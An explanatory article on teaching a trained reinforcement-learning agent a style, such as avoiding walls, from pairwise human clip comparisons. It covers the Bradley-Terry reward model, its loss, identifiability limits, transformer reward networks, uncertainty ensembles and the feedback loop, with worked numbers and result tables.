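# Teaching a trained reinforcement-learning agent a style from pairwise human preferences

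## What is a style reward, and why learn one from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. Most rewards measure success, such as points scored, distance covered or time taken. A style reward measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches a desired style, such as moving stealthily or driving recklessly. Hardly anybody can write a formula for this, but people can watch two short clips of an agent and pick the stealthier one. A neural network, called the reward network, can learn to predict these choices, and the agent can then train further on the network's output alongside its original reward.

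*Acting with Style* (Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin, 2021) proposed this approach for video games, where a single character acting out of keeping with the fictional world can break the illusion for the player. Agents outside games also face constraints on how they reach their goals, and the paper mentions safety, cultural expectation and fairness among them.

### Agents, policies and returns

At each step, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and the next state. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the whole subject as this feedback loop. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, written π. In the work covered here, the policy is usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions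 that the agent passes through. A clip is a short segment of a trajectory, shown to a person as video.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory with later rewards counting for less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives the standard definition: the best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \right]$$

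Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The expectation is an average over runs, since both the policy and the environment may be random. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

The beginner's tutorial *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) gives an example with five states, the last of which is the goal. The agent receives −1 for each step into an ordinary state and +5 for reaching the goal. If it goes straight from the first state to the fifth, it collects −1 three times and then +5, so its undiscounted return is 2. If it takes four extra steps, its return falls to −2. An agent that maximises this return will therefore hurry to the goal without being told to.

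The reward therefore determines what the agent learns to do. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the reward function as the definition of the task. Anything left out of the reward has no effect on training. In the five-state example, two routes of equal length would earn the same return, however different they looked to an observer. If the uglier of two routes were one step shorter, the agent would learn that one.

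### What the agent achieves, and how

According to the 2021 proposal, researchers have concentrated on what goal an agent achieves and neglected how it achieves it. Lin (2025) makes the same distinction more carefully in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on style in games. A goal concerns the intention behind a decision and its final outcome, while a style also includes the process that leads to that outcome. Lin adds that style exists only where an agent has several viable, distinguishable options. For example, an agent has no room for style in a corridor exactly as wide as itself, but it has plenty on an open floor with a couple of obstacles.

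In the *Acting with Style* experiment, the agent is a circle that moves on a two-dimensional plane and has to reach a smaller circle behind two rectangular walls. Its task reward, the numerical signal for doing the original job well, encourages it to get closer to the goal as quickly as possible. The agent therefore learns the shortest path, which runs along the walls, so it bumps into them and drags along them. Microsoft Research's companion blog post, *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, describes the experiment more fully.

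This behaviour scores very well on the task reward but looks wrong to a person. The researchers illustrated the problem with an exaggerated demonstration in *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game from Ninja Theory. A person, not a trained agent, deliberately steered a character so that it scraped along a wall towards its target. Human players seldom move like that. Taking the role of a game designer, the researchers wanted their agent to follow a more central path, as a human player might.

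### Why not write the penalty by hand?

The traditional remedy is reward shaping, which means adding further terms to the reward to steer the agent towards some behaviour. In this case an engineer would subtract a penalty for being close to a wall:

$$r_{\text{total}}(s) = r_{\text{task}}(s) - w \cdot c(s)$$

where $c(s)$ is large when the agent in state $s$ is near a wall and $w$ is a weight that somebody has to pick. Microsoft Research tried this. With too heavy a weight the agent swung far out around the walls, and so a second unwanted behaviour replaced the first. With too light a weight a shaping term makes no visible difference. The engineer has to search between the two by running the training again and again, and each run can take hours.

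Even with the right weight, the penalty only roughly describes what the designer wanted. The designer wanted the agent to move like a human, and distance from the walls is just one sign of that. A player in a hurry may well brush past a corner, and a penalty that depends on distance alone cannot treat that as natural and a long scrape along a wall as clumsy. The penalty also doesn't carry over from one game to another, and there is no obvious formula for styles such as "stealthy" or "boisterous". In a stealth game, the designer may want characters to creep along the edges of buildings, so the sign of the term would have to flip. In a game about cyborg warriors, characters should charge through the middle of the scene.

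The navigation experiment is weaker support for this argument than it may seem. The researchers checked whether the agent had picked up the style by measuring its mean distance from the nearest wall, which any engineer could have put into the reward directly. The experiment can show that comparisons teach an agent a style the researchers already knew how to measure, but not that they work for a style nobody can measure.

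### Recognising a style and describing it

Some of that evidence predates the Microsoft work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Its best-known example is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips, land upright and repeat. It is unclear how to write a reward for a backflip, and people cannot easily steer a body so unlike their own through one. But they can easily judge which of two clips looks more like a backflip, and the robot learned from 900 such judgements, which the researchers themselves made in less than an hour.

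Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks and on behaviours such as the backflip. A judge comparing two clips can consider only those two, without having to keep a scale, such as marks out of ten, steady over hundreds of clips.

Each comparison provides only one bit of information, which Aytemiz and colleagues concede is "not a lot at all". They suggest that rankings, demonstrations and existing animations might provide more. The argument that people can recognize behavior they can't demonstrate is also stronger for the backflip than for the navigation task, since a designer could use a controller to drive the circle along a central path. Comparisons are still convenient for the navigation task because the designer only has to state a preference, without writing code or being skilled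 with a controller.

### The people who judge and the people who write rewards

In a game studio, the designers who decide how a character should come across often can't change its behaviour themselves, because engineers implement it. If a style exists only as a term in a reward function, a designer who wants more menace or less wall-scraping must either learn reinforcement learning or ask an engineer to make the change.

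The Microsoft team had some reason to think this was a real obstacle. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020) interviewed 17 professionals who create game agents: seven from large commercial ("AAA") studios, four from small independent studios and six from industrial research labs. The interviews had set topics but open answers, and came to more than 21 hours of audio. The researchers transcribed them, tagged every passage that described a difficulty, and grouped the tags into themes.

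Seven of the 17 stressed the importance of a designer's control over the agent. One designer at a large studio worked with characters that ran on behaviour trees, which are hand-built diagrams of rules that determine what a character does next. Much of the logic was inside opaque blocks of code. The designer could reorder the blocks but had to ask an engineer for nearly any other change, including changes to the settings that would make one character differ from another.

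Those who used reinforcement learning also had to wait a long time for results. One engineer's game yielded about five samples of experience a second when the agent needed millions, so a single experiment ran for weeks. A designer at a research laboratory said each round of changes took days, which limited how many ideas they could try. Telling whether a change had helped was also difficult. One engineer found training graphs a poor guide to what a player would feel, and preferred to play against the agent, record its attempts and ask whether it seemed to be doing the right thing. This is close to judging clips, but there was no way to feed the judgements back into training.

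From these interviews, Jacob and colleagues drew up a list of research needs, with more authorial control for designers at the top. They also called for agents that people could adapt quickly after training instead of retraining from scratch. The study has obvious limits. The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants refer other participants, and only two of the 17 were designers by title; the other 15 were engineers. The complaint about dependence on engineers also concerned behaviour trees, so it shows that the division of labour causes trouble in general, not that reinforcement learning does. Two of the three interviewers later co-wrote the 2021 proposal. The interviews explain why they thought it worth building, but none of the interviewees had used it.

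### From preference learning to fine-tuning for style

The idea of training an agent on a person's preferences is about a decade older than the proposal. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag introduced it for robots in 2011, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. A robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert values, which it uses to find a new policy to demonstrate. They had swarms of robots in mind, where one knows what the swarm should do but not what reward each robot should get. Their 2012 paper, *APRIL*, improved how the demonstrations were chosen and needed only a couple of dozen rankings on two small test problems. Both methods had the expert judge whole runs. Also in 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used pairs of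 short snippets instead, which are easier to judge, although a program answered the queries in the experiments. Christiano and colleagues brought the approach to deep neural networks in 2017, with clips of one or two seconds and human judges. Aytemiz and colleagues adopted their method in 2021 for the narrower purpose of adding a style.

Because its purpose is narrower, the 2021 proposal starts with a competent base agent, which an engineer has trained on the task reward alone. The designer then compares clips of the agent, and it is fine-tuned, meaning that it continues training from its existing weights, on the task reward plus the style reward. The comparisons have to convey only the difference between how the agent already moves and how it should move, and 50 of them were enough in the navigation task. Christiano and colleagues started with an untrained policy and withheld the task reward,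 so their comparisons had to teach the agent everything, including how to stay upright or return a ball. Their first clips came from a network with random weights, whose movements are of little use to a designer who cares about elegance.

Fine-tuning also makes it easier to change an agent's style later. Under the usual practice, even a small change in behaviour can mean retraining the agent from scratch, and with runs as long as those in the interviews, a studio on a fixed schedule gets few attempts. Fine-tuning starts from a competent agent, so each new style needs only the additional training. Aytemiz and colleagues call the saving drastic, and their reasoning is sound, though they didn't measure it against training from scratch.

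One base agent can also serve for many styles. Engineers train it once, and designers can then turn copies of it into a creeping guard and a charging warrior without touching the code. The studios in the interviews already divided the work between engineers and designers, but their designers needed an engineer for each adjustment.

The agent has to stay competent at its task while it takes on the style, and these two goals can conflict. Aytemiz and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that a designer wants to drive recklessly. Reckless driving is not the fastest way round the track, but the agent still has to finish in the allotted time. Similarly, the central path in the navigation task is longer than the one along the walls. Every style of this kind lowers the task reward, so somebody has to decide how much reward the agent may give up.

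## How do choices between two clips become a reward function?

A designer who compares two clips makes one choice, but an agent in training needs a numerical reward at every step, and nobody can say what those rewards should be. Christiano and colleagues treated the rewards as hidden causes of the choice. The reward network scores each step, a formula uses the two clips' scores to predict which one the designer will pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the designer's choices. Most work on learning from comparisons still uses this scheme.

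### From step scores to a probability

Call the two clips σ¹ and σ². Each is a sequence of $k$ steps, and each step consists of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The reward network $\hat r$ takes one step as input and outputs a score, $\hat r(s,a)$. The score of a whole clip is the sum over its steps:

$$\hat R(\sigma^i) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

Here $i$ is the clip number, $t$ is the step number, and the hat marks an estimate. The network can be small; Christiano and colleagues used two layers of 64 units each for simulated robots.

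The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, converts the two sums into a probability:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)]\right)}$$

The expression σ¹ ≻ σ² means that the person prefers the first clip, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums, as the right-hand form shows. It is 0.5 if the sums are equal, 0.88 if the first clip's sum is higher by 2, and 0.98 if it is higher by 4. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

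In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives the worth of each option with some random error and picks the one that seems better. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Normally distributed errors give a very similar model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Bradley-Terry remains the usual model for pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains a simulated robot arm on the judgements of a vision-language model, uses Bradley-Terry for pairs and the related Plackett-Luce model for rankings of larger groups.

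Adding up the step scores also assumes that people give each moment of a clip the same weight and ignore whatever happens after the clip ends. Christiano and colleagues steered their paid judges towards this by telling them to consider only the events in the clip and to disregard how the agent had got into its situation.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people judge clips by their summed reward. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In another, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it ends before the penalty, but most viewers would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest replacing the sum with regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones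 available. Regret predicted people's choices better than the sum did in a grid-world delivery task given to online workers. However, regret is harder to use, because computing it requires the best policy, which is unknown during training. The objection to the sum probably matters less for style, where a designer judges the movement on the screen more than its consequences.

### Fitting the network to the answers

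At the start of training the scores are arbitrary. The network improves by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when it gave a low probability to the choice that the person actually made:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu) \in D} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

$D$ is the collection of answered comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm. The pair μ records the answer, with μ(1) = 1 and μ(2) = 0 if the person chose the first clip, and the reverse if they chose the second.

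Suppose the network's scores add up to 2.0 for the first clip and 1.2 for the second. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69. If the person chooses the first clip, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If they choose the second, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17.

The slope of the loss with respect to the first clip's sum is the predicted probability minus μ(1), and the slope for the second clip is its negative. If the person picks the first clip, as the network predicted, the slope is 0.69 − 1 = −0.31, so training pushes the first sum up and the second down. If the person picks the second clip, the slope is 0.69, so training pushes the sums the other way, more than twice as strongly. When the network has already predicted the person's answer with near certainty, training on that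 answer changes almost nothing.

Each comparison raises or lowers the scores of all the steps in a clip by the same amount, because every step counts equally in the clip's total. If an agent walks well for a second and then scrapes along a wall, losing one comparison lowers the scores of the good steps as well as the bad ones. The network learns to tell them apart over many comparisons, because wall contact keeps appearing in losing clips while ordinary walking appears in both winning and losing ones. It can also score steps that nobody has judged, as long as they resemble steps that people have judged.

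Shorter clips would reduce this blurring, but they make poor use of a person's time. When Christiano and colleagues cut the clips in their robot tasks to a single step, performance differed greatly, and they estimated that matching the original results would take significantly more comparisons. Longer clips carried more information per clip but less per frame. Judges also needed some time to understand even a very short clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. This was 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) and 25 steps for Atari games.

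The researchers also tested whether the network learned better from choices than from exact rewards. They trained it to predict each clip's true total reward, which a program supplied. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though an exact total contains more information than a choice, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the totals were hard to fit. Neither method was consistently better on Atari, where the researchers had limited the rewards to a narrow range.

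### Ties, mistakes and small datasets

People do not always have a preference, so the judges in the 2017 experiments could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie sets μ(1) and μ(2) to one half each, which pulls the two sums together. In the worked example, a tie would give a loss of 0.77, which falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the sums are equal. "Can't tell" removes the pair from the data. In the instructions for a pendulum-balancing task, two fallen pendulums are a tie, while a pendulum off the edge of the screen is a reason to answer "can't tell". Neither answer is rare. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), a person saw 1,064 pairs of drone clips, rejected 64 as impossible to judge and called 76 of the other 1,000 a tie.

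People also press the wrong key. The Bradley-Terry model allows for errors between similar clips, but it makes them almost impossible between very different ones, whereas a tired judge can slip on an easy pair too. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random. The probability in the worked example becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.69 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.67$$

The 10% assumption has little effect on close pairs but a large effect when the network scores one clip far above the other. Suppose one clip leads by 5 and the person picks the other by mistake. Under the plain formula, the loss is 5.0 and the slope is 0.99, so the mistake shifts the scores almost as strongly as any answer can. With the 10% assumption, the loss is 2.9 and the slope is only 0.11. The drawback is that a sincere but surprising answer loses just as much influence.

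The remaining precautions deal with the small amount of data. A neural network can memorise a few hundred answers without learning anything that applies to new clips. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, and averaged their predictions to even out individual mistakes. Each network learned from its own random sample of the answers, which was as large as the full dataset but drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared several times and others not at all. The networks tend to agree about behaviour that resembles the judged clips and to differ elsewhere. Their disagreement can also help determine which pairs to show next.

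For each network, the researchers held out a fraction 1/e of the answers, about 37%, which is roughly the share that a draw with replacement misses. They compared the loss on these held-out answers with the loss on the training answers. A much higher held-out loss is a sign that the network is memorising, and when this happened they strengthened a penalty on large network weights. They adjusted the penalty to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

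Finally, they normalised each network's scores before averaging, shifting and rescaling them to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. Otherwise, the network with the largest numbers would dominate the average. They could shift and rescale the scores freely because the comparisons did not determine the zero point or the scale.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding a constant $c$ to a reward function's score for every step raises the sum over a clip of $k$ steps by $kc$. If both clips have the same length, the difference between their sums stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. The constant therefore can't be determined from comparisons between equal-length clips, however many are collected.

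The constant does no harm if every episode has the same length, because it raises every policy's total reward by the same amount. If the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends, the constant can reverse which behaviour is best. In the five-state example from the previous section, the direct route had a total reward of 2 and a route with four extra steps had a total of −2. Adding 2 to the reward for each step raises these totals to 10 and 14. The agent should now take the longer route, even though any two clips of equal length still compare as before.

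Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their own experiments. In grid worlds with episodes of varying length, reward functions learned from clip sums performed catastrophically until the researchers added a stopgap correction. This happened both with human answers and with synthetic labels, which come from a program that compares clips using a known reward function. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. In the robot tasks, for example, a fall brought a penalty instead of ending the episode. Their stated reason was that the end of an episode gives the agent a hint about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the undetermined constant partly explains why fixed-length episodes are so common in this research.

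A style reward has this problem whenever the agent can finish its task early or late. Normalising to a mean of zero sets the constant arbitrarily. Steps with better style than average then earn a positive reward, so an agent may gain by delaying its goal to take more of them. If the constant is too low, every step earns a negative reward and the agent hurries, perhaps at the expense of the style. The task reward can counteract either tendency, depending on its weight.

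*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if people compared clips of all possible lengths with one another, their answers would determine the reward of every step that can occur. The proof needs infinitely many answers whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The comparisons also include single steps against empty clips, and a designer cannot sensibly say whether one step of walking looks better than nothing.

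It can also help to reward the agent for the change in its score from one step to the next. *MAPL* (2026), a method for robot locomotion, does this using a scoring network trained with the Bradley-Terry model. A constant added to every score cancels in the subtraction, and a robot whose score stays the same earns nothing for extra steps.

The scale of the reward is uncertain for a related reason. Some researchers multiply the sums in the formula by a rationality coefficient, β, which is high for a careful judge and near zero for one who answers at random. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every score, so we cannot tell from the answers alone whether the judge is careful and the differences are small, or the judge is careless and the differences are large. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that estimating β requires a calibration task with a known reward, which is not available for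 most tasks.

A judge who never makes a mistake would make it harder to learn how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues imagine a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one that leads with equal chance to a reward of -10 or to a prize. A perfectly consistent judge ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the -10 last, whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's inconsistency reveals the size of the gaps, since people waver more often over small ones. If the judge is never inconsistent, the network can always lower its training loss by inflating its scores. Doubling the sums in the worked example would cut the training loss for an agreeing answer from 0.37 to 0.18. The size of the gaps matters for style because the agent has to trade style against its task, and comparisons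 about style alone don't show how many seconds a more graceful route is worth.

### Styles that a single step cannot show

A score per step works well for a style that is visible in a single state, such as keeping away from walls, but badly for rhythm. For example, suppose a reward network takes only an agent's speed as input. In one clip the speeds are 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3, so the agent lurches. In another they are 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, so it speeds up once. The two clips contain the same steps in a different order, so their scores add up to the same total. The network therefore has to predict a 50% chance of each clip being chosen, however strongly people prefer one of them.

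A reward function that scores each step separately can sometimes capture change over time if the state includes recent history. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari reward network four consecutive frames, which together show movement. In Merk and colleagues' work, the drone's observations include its previous command, so the score for a step can reflect an abrupt change in commands. This doesn't work for patterns that take a second or two, such as a limp or a pause before an attack.

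Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward network that reads the whole clip. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which can relate any part of a sequence to any other. The score of step $t$ depends on all steps up to $t$, and each step also has a weight $w_t$ that depends on the entire clip. The weighted sum replaces the plain one in the Bradley-Terry formula:

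$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t \, \hat r_t(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t)$$

where $H$ is the length of the clip. If all weights are 1 and the score ignores earlier steps, this is the ordinary model again. The weights are there because people's judgements depend heavily on remarkable moments. In a maze task, they rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. The weights serve only to fit the comparisons. When the agent trains, the network reads its last $H$ steps and pays out the score of the latest one.

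Kim and colleagues compared this network with a per-step network and with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads sequences. They made the choices between clips themselves, 100 to 1,000 per task. The agents learned from fixed recordings of behaviour without acting in the environment. The table gives averages over four tasks in each group, with eight runs per task. The first two columns are scores relative to an expert, and the last is a success rate in percent.

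| Reward used to train the agent | Maze navigation | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step network | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| The benchmark's own task reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The advantage is large in the mazes and small for the robot arm, where the per-step network did better on one of the four tasks. These benchmarks also measure success rather than style. A demonstration with a one-legged robot comes closer to testing style. From 300 comparisons, the robot learned to do two backflips in a single jump, which an agent with a per-step reward failed to learn. To reward a double backflip, the network has to count the robot's rotations.

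In the main experiments, the policy still received only the current state as input. A reward that depends on the past can favour behaviour that such a policy cannot produce, because the policy has no record of what it did a second ago. An agent with a rhythmic style may therefore need its own memory as well as a reward network that processes sequences.

Synthetic labels can hide the weakness of per-step scores. They usually come from a program that adds up a known reward over each clip and picks the clip with the higher total, so they fit the per-step model by construction. Kim and colleagues found that the labels from such a program often differed from human judgments, for instance because the program didn't account for which way the robot was heading. On some easy tasks, the simpler reward networks did better with the program's labels than with human ones. *RLAF* (2025) generates its labels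 with an automaton, a small machine that tracks which events have happened and in what order, so these labels can reflect dependencies over time. However, somebody has to write the automaton, so this method can't be used for a style that nobody can specify.

Transformer reward networks have since become common, and some recent work addresses differences among the judges. *PrefMoE* (2026) points out that most methods fit one reward model, as if all the answers came from one consistent source, although large datasets collected from crowds or programs mix different standards. It uses a mixture of experts, in which several sub-networks specialise and a router weights their contributions. One designer with a clear idea may not need this, but several designers who disagree about what counts as menacing might, because a single reward network would learn a compromise that none of them had asked for.

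### Giving each step an uncertainty

If one clip's predicted score is 0.8 higher than the other's, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 0.69 probability of being preferred, whether the network has seen hundreds of similar clips or none. Merk and colleagues changed this in Reward Ensemble under Confidence (REC), a method they developed to teach a drone acrobatics. REC trains several networks together, each of which scores every step. For each step, it calculates the mean of these scores and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. It then treats the reward as a draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.

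A clip's total is then uncertain too. Its mean, $m$, is the sum of the step means. If the errors at different steps are independent, its variance, $d^2$, is the sum of the squared step deviations. The probability that the first clip has the higher total is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \Phi\left( \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}} \right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. With the earlier totals of 2.0 and 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each clip, the probability is 0.87. With a standard deviation of 2 it drops to 0.61. The same lead counts for more where the networks agree.

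This Gaussian formula has the same form as Thurstone's model, but its uncertainty comes from disagreement among REC's networks, whereas Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry place the randomness in the person's choices. The formula therefore makes no separate allowance for a person who is unsure about a pair on which the networks agree. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because neighbouring steps look alike and a network that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. For 25 steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, independent errors give the clip a deviation of 0.25. If each network makes the same error throughout the clip, the correct figure is 1.25, so REC underestimates the deviation by a factor of five.

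The networks' predictions could also converge until the deviations approach zero, and the formula would then become a rule that the clip with the higher total always wins. An extra loss term prevents this by pulling the average deviation per step towards 0.05. Before each retraining, REC also tests the networks on the newest answers and restarts the worst one with fresh weights.

During training, the agent's reward at each step is the mean score plus a random bonus that is never negative and tends to be larger where the networks disagree. The bonus draws the agent towards unfamiliar behaviour, where new comparisons would be most informative. In fine-tuning for style, it could also draw a competent agent away from what it does well.

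Merk and colleagues tested the parts of REC on a simulated walker, using 1,000 synthetic labels and three runs per version. The baseline, Preference PPO, fits its reward with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each row below adds one part to the row above, except the last, which shows PPO trained on the task's own reward. The scores are the highest average evaluation reached during training, with the standard deviation across runs.

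| Version | Score on the walker task |
|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 719.0 ± 9.3 |
| + Gaussian preference loss | 777.5 ± 66.2 |
| + random bonus for disagreement | 829.4 ± 55.5 |
| + restarting the worst network (full REC) | 815.1 ± 43.3 |
| PPO with the task's own reward | 930.7 ± 12.0 |

Full REC reached 88% of the score obtained with the task's own reward, against 77% for the baseline. The Gaussian loss added 58.5 points and the bonus another 51.9, while restarting networks lowered the score by 14.3 points but made the runs somewhat more alike. With three runs per version, the gain from each part is about as large as the variation between runs, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain. The order in which the researchers added the parts may also matter, because on the drone the bonus lowered the score until they added restarting. Of the preference-trained versions, the baseline was by far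 the most consistent across runs. The walker results show that modelling uncertainty can help when data are scarce, but they do not test how REC performs with an inconsistent judge, because the labels came from a program that never made a mistake.

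## How does the training loop run, step by step?

A reward network gives sensible scores only to behaviour that resembles the clips people have judged, and the agent's behaviour changes as it trains. The 2021 procedure therefore goes back and forth. The designer judges some clips, the agent trains on the reward that the network learned from them, and the designer then judges the new behaviour. Microsoft Research describes the loop in five steps. As pseudocode, with the settings that somebody has to choose, it looks like this:

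```
INPUTS    policy         the base agent, competent at its task
          task_reward    the original reward
          designer       a person who answers "left", "even" or "right"
          k, M, T        steps per clip, pairs per round, training steps per round
OUTPUTS   policy         the agent with the style
          style_reward   the fitted reward network

comparisons = empty list
repeat until the designer is satisfied:
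    1. trajectories = run policy in the environment
    2. choose M pairs of k-step clips from trajectories
       for each pair: show both clips to the designer
                      add the pair and the answer to comparisons
    3. update style_reward to fit comparisons
    4. train policy for T steps on style_reward combined with task_reward
    5. return to step 1, so that the updated policy produces new trajectories
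```

### One round of the loop

The first round starts with the base agent, which already reaches its goal. It runs in the environment without learning, while the software records its states and actions to show later as video.

The designer then sees two clips side by side and clicks "left", "even" or "right". The prototype lacks the "can't tell" button that the judges in 2017 had, so a designer who cannot make sense of a pair has to click "even". The reward network then learns to score the two clips equally, although nobody judged them equal.

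The software updates the reward network by minimising the loss from the previous section, which needs no new experience from the environment. Training the policy takes far longer. The reward network scores each state the agent visits, the software combines this score with the task reward, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the total. The updated policy produces new trajectories, which give the designer new clips to compare.

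A reward network with random weights would push a competent agent in a random direction, so in the first round the designer has to answer some comparisons before the policy starts to train. Christiano and colleagues took a similar precaution with Atari games, training the reward network on its first comparisons for 200 passes before the agent started learning, to lower the risk that the agent would learn a bad policy and never recover.

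*Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a tutorial for the open-source library imitation, shows the log of a short run. The agent learns to control a pendulum from scratch, without a task reward, so the run follows the 2017 method more closely than the 2021 one. A program answers the comparisons. Each clip lasts 100 steps, half an episode, and the agent trains for about 2,000 steps after each batch of answers.

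| Round | New comparisons | Total | Answers the reward network fits (%) | Agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 85.0 | −1,200 |
| 2 | 51 | 71 | 87.9 | −1,130 |
| 3 | 41 | 112 | 94.5 | −1,160 |
| 4 | 34 | 146 | 95.8 | −1,190 |
| 5 | 29 | 175 | 96.9 | −1,210 |
| 6 | 25 | 200 | 95.5 | −1,210 |

By the end, the reward network fits nearly all the answers, but the agent controls the pendulum no better than at the start. The tutorial deliberately keeps the demonstration to 5 iterations and recommends 60 for better performance. Still, a well-fitted reward network doesn't show that the agent has learned the style.

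### How long a clip should be

A clip has to be long enough to show the style. One second is enough to see an agent scrape along a wall, but not to see whether it took a central route or the shortest one. The one- to two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used may therefore be too short for some styles.

Later tests also favour clips over single steps. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method that trains simulated robots on stored experience, taught a four-legged robot to walk better with longer clips than with single steps. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a method that learns from several judges with conflicting preferences, compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps on a simulated running robot. Each judge answered 300 comparisons. The agents trained with shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps, while the agent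 trained with 50-step clips kept improving and overtook them. The researchers suggest that longer clips give the reward network more context. In both tests a program gave the answers, so the results don't account for the extra time a person needs to judge a longer clip.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) got more training data out of each answer by cutting many pairs of shorter snippets from every judged pair and giving them the same answer as the original. This improved performance on most of their tasks. The method relies on the preferred clip being better more or less throughout, so it suits a steady habit such as keeping away from walls. If the designer preferred a clip for one menacing pause, most of the snippets would get an answer unrelated to their content.

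### How often to ask, and how long to train in between

Lee and colleagues describe the schedule by how many training iterations pass between feedback sessions and how many pairs the designer judges in each session. If the total number of comparisons is fixed, smaller, more frequent sessions keep the comparisons closer to what the agent is currently doing but interrupt the designer more often. For example, a designer could split the navigation study's 50 comparisons into five sessions of ten.

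If the agent trains too briefly between sessions, the new clips look like the old ones and the designer answers the same questions again. If it trains too long, the policy may move far into behaviour that is missing from the comparisons used to train the reward network, and the designer cannot correct it until the next session.

Christiano and colleagues asked most often at the beginning. On the robot tasks they collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy, which is 175 out of 700. After that, the rate of questions fell with the number of training steps $T$ in proportion to

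$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it had halved after two million steps and dropped to a quarter after six million. They wanted a usable reward early on, but they also needed answers later, when the agent reached new states. The pendulum tutorial's schedule falls in a similar way after its first small batch. Fine-tuning gives less reason to ask so much at the start, because the base agent can already do its task.

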